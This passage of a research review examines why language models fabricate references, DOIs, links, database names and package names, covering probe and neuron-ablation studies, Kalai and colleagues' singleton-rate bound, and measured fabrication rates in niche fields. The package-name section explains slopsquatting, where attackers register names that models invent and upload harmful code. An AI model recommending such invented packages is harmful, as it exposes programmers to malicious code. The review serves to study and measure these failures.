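Seifi and Seyfi reach the same conclusion and advise checking every reference. Of the 39 fabricated references with an identifier, 36 had one that was broken or led to the wrong paper, so following it would have exposed them. The other three had working identifiers, so someone who checked only that the link worked would have accepted those references as real.

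### Tracing errors to parts of a model

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and looked for internal differences between inventing a DOI and inventing a title. They first had nine models generate roughly 108,000 references on 50 topics in computer science, without search. A program looked up each title, author list, venue, year and DOI in OpenAlex, a public index of research, and a model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases.

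Every model got the author list wrong more often than any other field. With fifteen references per prompt, no model got it right more than about 13% of the time. This reverses the ranking in the BibTeX test, because there the prompt named the first author and the scorer checked only that surname, while here the model had to choose a paper and recall its authors unaided. The citation style, such as APA or Vancouver, made no measurable difference.

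The DOI results are harder to interpret. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, although a title is much easier to memorise. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model had memorised unusually many identifiers. Their checking method could also explain the result, because the program looked up each reference by its DOI if it had one. If a model attached the DOI of an unrelated paper, the program would mark the DOI right, since it matched the record it led to, and the title and authors wrong. The second round of checks may have corrected some of these cases.

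The researchers then trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a model, here to predict whether a field is false. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false value above a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields. A probe trained to detect false titles is thus almost useless for detecting false DOIs. Probes transferred noticeably better between fields in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B.

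This is consistent with the clustering of errors in finished records. Two fields can be wrong together because the model lacks information about the paper, even if the signs of error differ between them. But this difference suggests that a single confidence score for a whole record could miss a false value in one field.

Chen and colleagues next searched for neurons associated with errors. A neuron is one of the model's small computing units, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has about 1.77 million of the type they examined. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, selected the few that best predicted errors, and repeated the selection on 20 random subsets of the data. They kept neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the repetitions and whose higher activity was associated with more errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for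 venues and 30 for DOIs.

To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers changed their activity while the model wrote new references.

| Field | Unchanged | Field's neurons amplified fourfold | Field's neurons switched off | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
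| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying these neurons lowered accuracy in every field, which Chen and colleagues regard as the clearest evidence that the neurons promote errors. But they did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so some of the damage may come from disturbing the model at all. Amplifying the title neurons also cut DOI accuracy from 54.6% to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than an effect specific to titles.

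Switching the neurons off improved accuracy for titles and authors but reduced it for years and venues. Each condition covered only about a hundred references, so the improvement for DOIs was less than one reference. Switching off the selected neurons worked better than switching off random ones in four of the five fields, with a p-value of 0.062, just short of the usual threshold. The experiments covered only one model and one discipline. They give reasonable support for a link between particular neurons and false titles or author names, but almost no evidence that switching neurons off can stop a model from inventing DOIs.

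### Links and database names

A wrong page number in a reference list may go unnoticed, but software acts on a link or a database name at once. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave as sources. If a link failed, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

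Between 5.4% and 18.5% of links failed, depending on the system, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues call the second range a conservative lower bound on the share of invented links. This is doubtful, because the archive doesn't cover the whole web, and a real page it never saved would count as invented once it disappeared.

Eight of the systems were models with a search tool, and two were research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. Of the agents' links, 10.7% were dead and unarchived, compared with 4.8% for the search models. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, but only 3.5% for OpenAI's, which was lower than for most of the search models. Google's agent gave 113 links per report, of which about 15 were apparently invented.

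A database query with one wrong name doesn't run. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, asked GPT-4o-mini to turn 500 questions into database queries without telling it what the tables and columns were called. Only 12 queries ran and gave the right answer. The other 488 failed, mainly because the model guessed names that weren't in the database. For instance, each column name in the database starts with a short prefix for its table, so the model would write ORDERDATE where the real column was O_ORDERDATE.

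The model could not have known these names, so the test shows how it guesses, not how often such errors occur in ordinary use. When Mishra and colleagues supplied the names and checked the queries against them, only 2.6% failed to run, but 174 of the 500 returned the wrong result. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) points out that models also invent the links between tables and the values used to filter them. These errors can produce a believable number with no error message, which makes them more dangerous than a misspelt column name.

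### Package names

Programmers build software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code often name packages to install, and some of these don't exist. The standard measurement comes from Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2025), who had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found 205,474 different invented names. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages the models recommended were invented. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

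Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had closed. The best commercial models had barely improved, since GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 3.6% in the earlier study.

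These figures depend on how researchers decide that a package doesn't exist. Churilov first compared names with lists saved in 2025, then checked them again on the live registries in November 2026. The second check lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, because some packages had appeared after the lists were made and some apparent inventions were correct code. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, give an example of correct code that looks invented. Python programs use an image-processing package under the name cv2, but the name to install is opencv-python, so a simple check would wrongly report cv2 as fabricated.

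The rate also depends on the request, so a single percentage for a model is hard to interpret without a description of the prompts. Raj and Sahu tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found invented packages in 0–10% of routine tasks. The figure rose to 40–73% with prompts written to tempt the models into naming packages that don't exist. In Churilov's data, models invented more names when answering questions written by a language model than when answering real ones from the programming site Stack Overflow.

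An invented package name usually causes only an error message, because the registry has nothing to install. But if someone registers the name and uploads harmful code under it, the installation succeeds and the code runs on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. Almost anyone can publish a package, and the registry doesn't review first-time uploads.

The attack works only if the same false name keeps coming up, because the attacker has to register it before the victim's model produces it. The random digits at the end of an invented DOI would rarely recur. Package names are usually made of ordinary words that describe what the code does, so a model's guesses tend to fall on a few natural-sounding combinations. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented names were each produced by only one model. But Churilov found 104 names that all five of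 his models invented, and an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products.

Few people seem to have registered invented package names so far. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study had been registered six months later. The names in the part of his list that accidentally became public were registered no faster than the others, although the data can't rule out an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points. The danger is still real, because at least 23 of the names that models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages that the registries had removed, and after the tests someone registered another invented name with harmful code.

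Checking that a package exists catches harmless inventions, which would have failed to install anyway, but misses names that an attacker has already registered. Raj and Sahu's detector therefore also checks whether the package's name and registry details look suspicious.

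## Rare facts: what thin training data implies in theory

Without a search tool, a model can recall a DOI or a birthday only if its training data contained it. Statisticians can estimate how much a body of text leaves out by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to prove a lower limit on how often certain models give false answers.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

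Suppose a librarian reads 20 web pages about digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder and notes which trial each page discusses. Four trials come up six, four, three and two times, and five others come up once each. The Good-Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the approximate chance that the next page will discuss a trial that isn't on the list. It is the number of trials seen exactly once divided by the number of pages, which here is 5/20, or 25%.

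This works because five of the 20 pages have a trial that appears on none of the other 19. A page picked at random from the 20 therefore has a 25% chance of containing a trial that is missing from the rest, and the next page should have about the same chance of containing a new one.

The estimate divides the five trials that appear once by the 20 pages, giving 25%. Dividing by the nine trials would give 56%, which is too high because the next page is more likely to discuss a common trial than a rare one. With so few pages, 25% is still a rough estimate. Kalai and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error in the supplement to their *Nature* article. At 99% confidence, the margin is 0.6 percentage points for a million independent observations but over 100 points for 20, so the formula sets no limit on the error here.

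For a language model, the pages correspond to training examples and the trials to facts. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Collecting more data can lower this rate, but perhaps not by much. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many large collections, a constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. That share is measured against distinct items, like the five trials in nine, so it can stay constant while the singleton rate falls.

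### The arbitrary-facts theorem

The theorem assumes a simplified world. Each question arrives with a fixed probability, and questions about famous people come up more often. Each question has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, independently of every other question. When a question appears in the training data, the text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". The model learns from these examples and then answers questions that arrive with the same probabilities.

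Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that the model gives a false answer to the next question.
- sr is the singleton rate, which ignores examples that say "I don't know".
- |E| is the number of false answers in a question's response set, and min|E| is the smallest such number for any question.
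- *N* is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- δ measures miscalibration. Call an answer likely if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E|. Then δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to likely answers and the total probability that the same answers have in the training distribution.

The constants in the *Nature* supplement are the same. In its proof, the sampling term is 6 ln(3*N*/γ)/√*N*, where γ is the chance that the bound fails. When γ is 1%, the numerator is 34.2 + 6 ln *N*, which Kalai and colleagues round up to 35 + 6 ln *N*.

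They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit. They describe a learner that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions it abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks at random from the response set. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate satisfies

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√*N*,

where max|E| is the largest number of false answers for any question.

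Birthdays have 364 false answers each. If the singleton rate is 0.2 and calibration is perfect, the two formulas give these limits:

| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower limit for any calibrated model | Upper limit for the memorising learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.417 | none (the formula gives −2.22) | 0.61 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
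| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With 1,000 examples, the lower limit is below zero, so it places no constraint on the error rate. With 100 million examples, a calibrated model must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, and the memorising learner gets no more than about 20% wrong. The upper limit applies only to this idealised learner, and a real model can do much worse.

At a singleton rate of 0.2, the theorem's lower limit rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. Far fewer texts are likely to discuss trials of apps for body dysmorphic disorder, so the theorem gives no useful limit for the clinician's topic alone. It can give one for large classes of facts, such as all birthdays.

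The limit is also an average over all questions. The memorising learner is right about everyone whose birthday it has seen, but when it gives a date for anyone else, it is wrong 364 times in 365. A clinician who mostly asks about obscure trials would see a far higher error rate than the average.

### Why unseen facts become errors

The proof starts with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Half of the test items pair a question with a valid response from the training distribution, and the other half with a random false one. An answer counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E|. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false answers is at least twice its error rate on this test, minus 2/min|E| and minus δ.

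A model can't do better than chance, on average, on this test for birthdays that the training data never mentions, because nothing in the data indicates the right date. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It then rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the items wrong. If it puts all its probability on one date, that date is nearly always wrong, so it still gets about half of the items wrong.

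The factors of two and one half cancel, so the rate of false answers is at least about the share of questions whose answers are absent from the training data. The Good-Turing estimate of that share is the singleton rate. The sampling term allows for error in this estimate and for the possibility that chance makes the model's guesses unusually accurate.

### How well the premises hold

Real answers are rarely strictly arbitrary, because patterns often narrow the choice. Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version of the theorem without questions or abstentions, allow for such patterns with a factor *r*, which compares the most likely unseen fact with the average one. One of the terms subtracted from their lower limit on the hallucination rate grows in proportion to *r*, so a strong enough pattern removes the guarantee. In their example, if many people order the same lunch every day, a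 model can learn their habits and may hallucinate less often.

Facts can also overlap. If the training data records that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a restaurant last Tuesday, it also shows that she has eaten there. The theorem treats every fact as separate, so it can overstate how much a model has to guess.

Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a model that has only been pretrained. If such a model gave its likely answers too much probability as a group, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its prediction error on the training text. Training tends to reduce this error, so δ should end up small. The assumption is much weaker after post-training, which can worsen calibration.

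A model can't necessarily avoid errors by becoming miscalibrated, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how often a model produces statements that aren't in its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: true statements are rare, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose that at most 1,000 statements are true and a million lie outside the training data. Their result then implies a 95% probability that at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. A larger training set doesn't change this percentage, and neither does concentrating on a single confident guess, which will almost certainly be wrong. In this framework, a model can be sure of avoiding false statements only if it adds nothing new.

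Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model wrote sentences that weren't in the data, the more often human and AI judges marked its output as a hallucination. But the judges only decided whether the text could pass as a review, so the experiment has little bearing on false dates or DOIs.

The result is stronger because it assumes error-free training data. Real text contains mistakes that models can repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the limit.

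The theory also assumes that training examples are independent and that users' questions follow the same distribution, which is harder to defend. Websites copy from one another, and developers delete many of the duplicates before training. People like the clinician also ask about obscure subjects more often than others write about them, so the singleton rate of the training text can be much lower than the share of users' questions that the model can't answer.

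### Why a model that abstains escapes the limit

The lower limit applies to base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. A base model imitates text, and people who write about someone's birthday usually know it. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a made-up opening, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true ending. A base model is still unlikely to continue with an admission of ignorance, because its training data doesn't contain sentences that break off that way. For the same reason, a calibrated base model will usually complete a sentence about someone's birthday with a plausible date, whether or not it has any information about the person.

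Suppose instead that a model has memorised every birthday in its training data and responds "I don't know" to the other 20% of questions. It makes no errors, although the singleton rate is 0.2. The theorem allows this because the model is miscalibrated. Its likely responses, including "I don't know", have a total probability of 1 under the model, but only 0.8 in the training text, where every example states a date. So δ is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves no lower limit on the error rate.

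Kalai and colleagues point out that a program can lack any number of facts and still never hallucinate. Their example looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of the work says it is a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

Sparse training data therefore makes a model more likely to lack a fact, but doesn't force it to invent one. Whether the model invents one depends on what happens after pretraining, including how developers grade guesses and abstentions.

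Models can also abstain too often. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rarely mentioned knowledge, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn that post-training can teach a model to avoid obscure questions in general. A model that has learned the DOI of a little-known trial may then withhold it.

### Testing the singleton prediction

Developers rarely release the training data of commercial models, so outsiders can't count the singletons in it. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead created small datasets in which they could set the singleton rate themselves. ("Monofact" is another word for a fact that appears once.)

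In their simplest experiment, each fact was a film record with six parts: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They repeated some records more than others, trained each model on 10,000 of them and had it generate 10,000 more. These were bigram models, which choose each part based only on the one before it. Such a model can give a film the right director and then the genre of another film by that director. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the full set of true records.

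As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate only because the models were miscalibrated, and miscalibration increased as singletons became more common. The experiment supports the predicted direction, but Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied considerably with the model and the data, so they treat the theorem as a guide and don't test the inequality strictly.

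They then fine-tuned four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name and six details, such as a birth date, college and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster. This is better evidence than the film records because these models write ordinary sentences. But they are very small by current standards, and fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is very different from pretraining on the web.

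Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making the models overconfident about a few examples. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages made little difference in any of the models.

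The 40% reduction applies to biographies the model wrote without being asked about anyone in particular. A model can improve on that measure by writing more often about the people it has learned best. When the researchers asked for a named person's details, T5-Small was about as accurate as before the repetition, whereas a model trained without repetition kept improving. Writing more often about familiar subjects doesn't help the clinician, who asks about a particular trial.

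### How many exposures a model needs

The memorising learner in the theorem never forgets an answer, even one it has seen only once. Real models often forget, so they can make errors on facts that appear several times in their training data. Counting only singletons therefore underestimates how many facts they are missing.

Each training example slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Badhe and colleagues explain that a fact's expected influence on these changes is proportional to how often it appears in the training data. A rare fact therefore has a weak and irregular influence, and later training on common material can overwrite it. A model can also reduce its average prediction error by learning what is typical. For example, it may predict that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. This is likely to be right for most people born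 there at the time, but wrong for the few whom anyone is likely to ask about.

Researchers have not found a fixed number of exposures that is enough for a model to learn a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) tracks recall in several models pretrained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia, and compares it with the number of times each fact had appeared. It measures learning as a curve, because there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact. *FictionalQA* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, reports consistent evidence that repetition increases memorisation and that larger models need fewer repetitions. But too much repetition can make a model worse overall, and removing duplicates often improves it, so repeating examples to reduce hallucination calls for caution.

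Later training also affects whether a model retains a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact and then on ten others. When the researchers taught the later facts through varied examples, retention of the original fact was 47.8% or 44.2%, depending on how they had taught it. Repeating the same statements instead lowered retention by an average of 37.6 percentage points, to roughly 8%. How they taught the original fact made much less difference.

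The model retained some information about the facts it had forgotten. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact after the repeated-statement training, but in the median case the statement itself kept 69% of its original increase in probability. A model can therefore assign a higher probability to a trial's title after training on it, yet fail to supply the title when someone asks.

### How much a model can store

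Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited storage could also explain why models fabricate details of references that appear many times in their training data. In controlled experiments on simple facts, such as the capital of a country, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) put the figure at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

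To estimate roughly how much capacity references need, suppose there are 100 million papers and each takes 200 bits to record, enough for a five-digit DOI suffix (16.5 bits) and much else. The total is 20 billion bits, or 10 billion parameters at 2 bits each. A 7-billion-parameter model couldn't hold all of this even if it learned nothing else, but it would take up less than 2% of DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters.

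*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a less optimistic estimate from 2024, that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata. References also share a model's limited capacity with everything else it learns, and training doesn't reserve any of that capacity for them.

Lack of space is therefore a plausible cause of invented references in a small model that runs on the clinic's own computer. It is less plausible for the largest models, which have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. If one of those models lacks the DOI of a little-cited trial, the more likely reason is that the DOI appeared too rarely in training for the model to retain it.

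## Small research fields: measured fabrication rates

Researchers who study whether models fabricate more in niche fields lack access to commercial training data. They need other measures to decide which fields are niche, and these measures often give conflicting results.

### Four meanings of "niche"

A literature is sparse if a model's training data rarely mentions it. Researchers use the number of publications, the number of citations and the amount of public attention as proxies because they can look these up, but of these four measures, only the number of mentions directly affects what the model can remember.

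The proxies can conflict. A disease with only three drug trials may have thousands of news stories about it. Structural engineers publish a great deal, but much of their work is behind subscriptions and may not be in the training data. A paper from this year has few citations, whatever the size of its field.

In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't*, He, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of times an entity appears in Wikidata is a good proxy for how often it appears in a model's training text. They used the OLMo models, whose developer, Ai2, has published 11 terabytes of training text called Dolma. They searched Dolma for every name of each person, place or other entity in a large subset of Wikidata, then compared these counts with how often each entity appears in Wikidata.

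The Wikidata and Dolma counts had a correlation of 0.291 on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Either logged count therefore accounts for less than 9% of the variation in the other. If both logged counts followed a bell curve, an entity in the rarer half by Wikidata count would also be in the rarer half by Dolma count about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the counts were unrelated.

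Some of the mismatch may come from the search, which matches text and can't distinguish people who share a name. Even so, a study that uses Wikidata to label entities as rare will probably put many of them in the wrong group. Random mislabelling makes the difference between groups look smaller than it is, so the study can miss a real effect of rarity. A proxy can also exaggerate the effect if it is linked to another cause of errors, such as how recently a paper appeared. The correlation of 0.291 applies only to Wikidata, and citation counts may be a better or worse guide to training data.

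Counts of names in the training text give clearer evidence that rarity matters. In one study, He and colleagues asked the model OLMo2-32B whether two people were married, using real couples in which one spouse appeared at least 100,000 times in that text. When the other spouse appeared fewer than 1,000 times, the model recognised 71% of the marriages with the famous spouse named first and 45% with the obscure one first. When the less famous spouse appeared 10,000 to 100,000 times, the figures were 75% and 66%. Since every couple was real, a bias towards answering "yes" would produce high scores without any information about the couples, but it can't easily explain why the order of the names mattered most for the rarest people.

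### Three disorders, six reviews

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short papers on 42 questions of the kind first-year students write about, such as the effects of Brexit on the British economy. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Walters and Wilder avoided specialised scientific subjects, so these rates are a historical baseline for familiar topics.

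In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues tested how often GPT-4o fabricates references on three disorders, including less familiar ones. They had it write two literature reviews on each disorder, one general and one on digital treatments. They looked for each reference in several databases and, if that failed, in the journal issue where it should have been. GPT-4o had fabricated 35 of the 176 references. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

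| Review | References | Fabricated | Real, with errors | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 35 | 1 (3%) | 8 (23%) | 26 (74%) |
| Depression, digital treatments | 33 | 3 (9%) | 15 (45%) | 15 (45%) |
| Binge eating, general | 36 | 6 (17%) | 12 (33%) | 18 (50%) |
| Binge eating, digital treatments | 24 | 11 (46%) | 5 (21%) | 8 (33%) |
| Body dysmorphic, general | 31 | 10 (32%) | 18 (58%) | 3 (10%) |
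| Body dysmorphic, digital treatments | 17 | 4 (24%) | 6 (35%) | 7 (41%) |

The contrast with depression fits the idea that models fabricate more where the literature is thin. But there is no sign that the rate rises steadily as research gets scarcer, because binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder had almost the same rate even though researchers have studied body dysmorphic disorder less. The design also can't separate the effect of little research from that of little public attention, since depression has the most of both.

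Narrowing the topic had inconsistent effects. For binge eating disorder, the fabrication rate rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialised one. For body dysmorphic disorder, it fell from 32% to 24%, although the specialised topic has very few trials. The 24% is based on 4 fabrications among 17 references, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 47%. If two more of the 17 had been fabricated, the rate would have risen instead of fallen.

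References on body dysmorphic disorder were more accurate in the specialised review, where 7 of the 13 real ones were fully correct, compared with 3 of 21 in the general review. This may be because a few trials that every review cites are easier to memorise than a large, scattered literature. The model also stopped at 17 references in the specialised review, short of the 20 requested, and may have left out some that it would otherwise have invented. Neither explanation accounts for binge eating disorder, where the model gave 24 references in the specialised review and made up nearly half of them.

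These comparisons all come from one model and one run of each prompt. The significance tests treat the 176 references as independent, but references in the same review share a prompt and can influence one another. The effective sample size for comparing topics is therefore closer to six than to 176, and a second run might have changed the order of the two less-studied disorders. The difference between depression and the others is large enough to be credible, but the exact percentages aren't reliable estimates for the clinician's topic.

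### Citation counts and recall

Citation counts allow a finer comparison because each paper has its own. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. The model returned each paper as a record with fields for authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages. Niimi checked the 100 records by hand and found that 15 were fully correct, 68 described real papers but contained some errors, and 17 matched no known paper.

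For the real papers, Niimi used software to compare the wording of each record with the correct one. Identical records score 1. The scores rose with the paper's citation count on Google Scholar, along the fitted line

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations).

Each doubling of the citation count adds about 0.06 to the score, and the fitted line accounts for 56% of the variation in scores. It predicts 0.53 for a paper with 90 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000. A record with invented co-authors, journal and page numbers still scored 0.798, so the scores should not be read as percentages of correct fields.

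Niimi also reports that the model starts to shift from composing records to recalling them at about 90 citations, and reproduces them almost word for word above 1,248. The lower threshold is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to rescaled scores, so it depends partly on the best and worst records in the sample. The upper threshold is the lowest citation count among the near-perfect records. Records above it can still be wrong, and Niimi's examples of errors include papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. In the last of these, GPT-4.1 merged two famous papers by the same lead author and added a subtitle that belongs to neither.

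A separate comparison exaggerates the effect of citations. Niimi split all 100 records at the median of 818 citations and scored them from 0 (fabricated) to 2 (fully correct). The high-citation group averaged 1.245 and the low-citation group 0.725. But a paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so the 17 fabricated records presumably all fell into the low group. If so, the real papers in that group averaged about 1.09, and most of the gap disappears. The fitted line covers only real papers, so it avoids this problem but can't show how the fabrication rate changes with citations.

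Among the partly correct records, titles and first authors were steadily more accurate as citation count rose. Co-authors and journals were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was most active. A simpler possible explanation is the prompt, which asked for recent papers and used 2023 as the example year. In all four published examples of errors, the model gave 2023 for a paper from 2020, 2021 or 2022.

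These results come from busy areas of computer science, where even the median record had hundreds of citations. They support a link between prominence and recall, but they don't show how many citations are enough for reliable recall in a clinical field where 90 may be a lot. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, a 2026 follow-up, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash a similar task, and Niimi cites it as evidence that newer models still fabricate references.

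### Differences between disciplines

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) compared ten small and mid-sized models on 101 topics from four disciplines. The models included GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of Llama 4, all without search. Software looked for each of their 69,557 references in three databases and scored how closely the title, authors and year matched. Naser classed 26.6% of the references in artificial intelligence as hallucinated, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

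Naser attributes this order to training data, because much research on artificial intelligence is free to read online and much research on structural engineering is not. The references that matched a real paper support this account. Between 77% and 92% of them were free to read, depending on the model, compared with roughly half of all published research. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to about 1,130, while typical medians in the four disciplines were 50 to 100.

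Naser's percentages need a large correction because he counted a reference as real only if it scored at least 80 out of 100. More than half of the references classed as hallucinated scored between 65 and 79, and when a model with web search checked 75 of these, it classified 71 as genuine. If every reference in that range counts as a real paper with errors, the overall rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. Naser doesn't give rates by discipline under this more lenient standard, so the 50.1% for structural engineering isn't comparable with the 29% that Linardon and colleagues found for body dysmorphic disorder.

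When Naser asked for recent advances, 74.1% of references failed the strict test, compared with 55.0% when the prompt asked for the most important papers. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The models in the BibTeX test also did worse on recent papers. This makes sense because newer papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some may have appeared after training ended.

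However, both of these rates are higher than the overall 41.7%, which is impossible if the two prompts produced all the references. Naser doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the study had another task, in which the model chose five papers from a list of real ones, and this may have lowered the overall rate. The number of prompts is consistent with that. Each model received 1,212 prompts that called for references, and 101 topics with two wordings and three repetitions account for only 606 of them. If the other 606 used the list, the rates by discipline mix recall with copying and understate how often models fail from memory. Strict matching has the opposite effect. The ranking of the disciplines may still be right, but the size of the gaps between them is uncertain.

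Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics and found no references in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that requests for references cause the fabrication, but this control can't settle that because the prompts told the models not to cite anything.

Fabrication rates varied even more between models than between disciplines, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the neurocritical care study found a similarly wide range. GPT-5-mini gave about half as many references as most of the other models, which may partly explain its lower rate.

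Other tests rank the disciplines differently. In the BibTeX test, Rao and Callison-Burch found medicine the hardest of four disciplines, while materials science and quantum computing were easier than artificial intelligence. Their models could search, so the ranking may reflect how easily search tools find each literature. A discipline is also a broad category, and *GhostCite* (2026) instead compares 40 subfields within computer science.

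### Results for newer models

Differences between fields persist in GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these studies. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave the model the details and abstracts of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. They ran every request at low and high reasoning effort. The share of references they could verify rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, and the share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. The rest were possible matches.

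At the low setting, the average share of verified references ranged from 53.3% in the worst field to 85.6% in the best. More reasoning raised the share in every field, by 1.8 to 12.0 points. Some of the spread between fields may come from the databases, since the software can't verify as many genuine references in a field that relies on books or reports. The samples were also small in the humanities (12 papers) and one group of social sciences (13 papers). All 1,000 papers came from the top quarter of journals, so the results may well overstate how many references would be verified in a literature as small as the clinician's.

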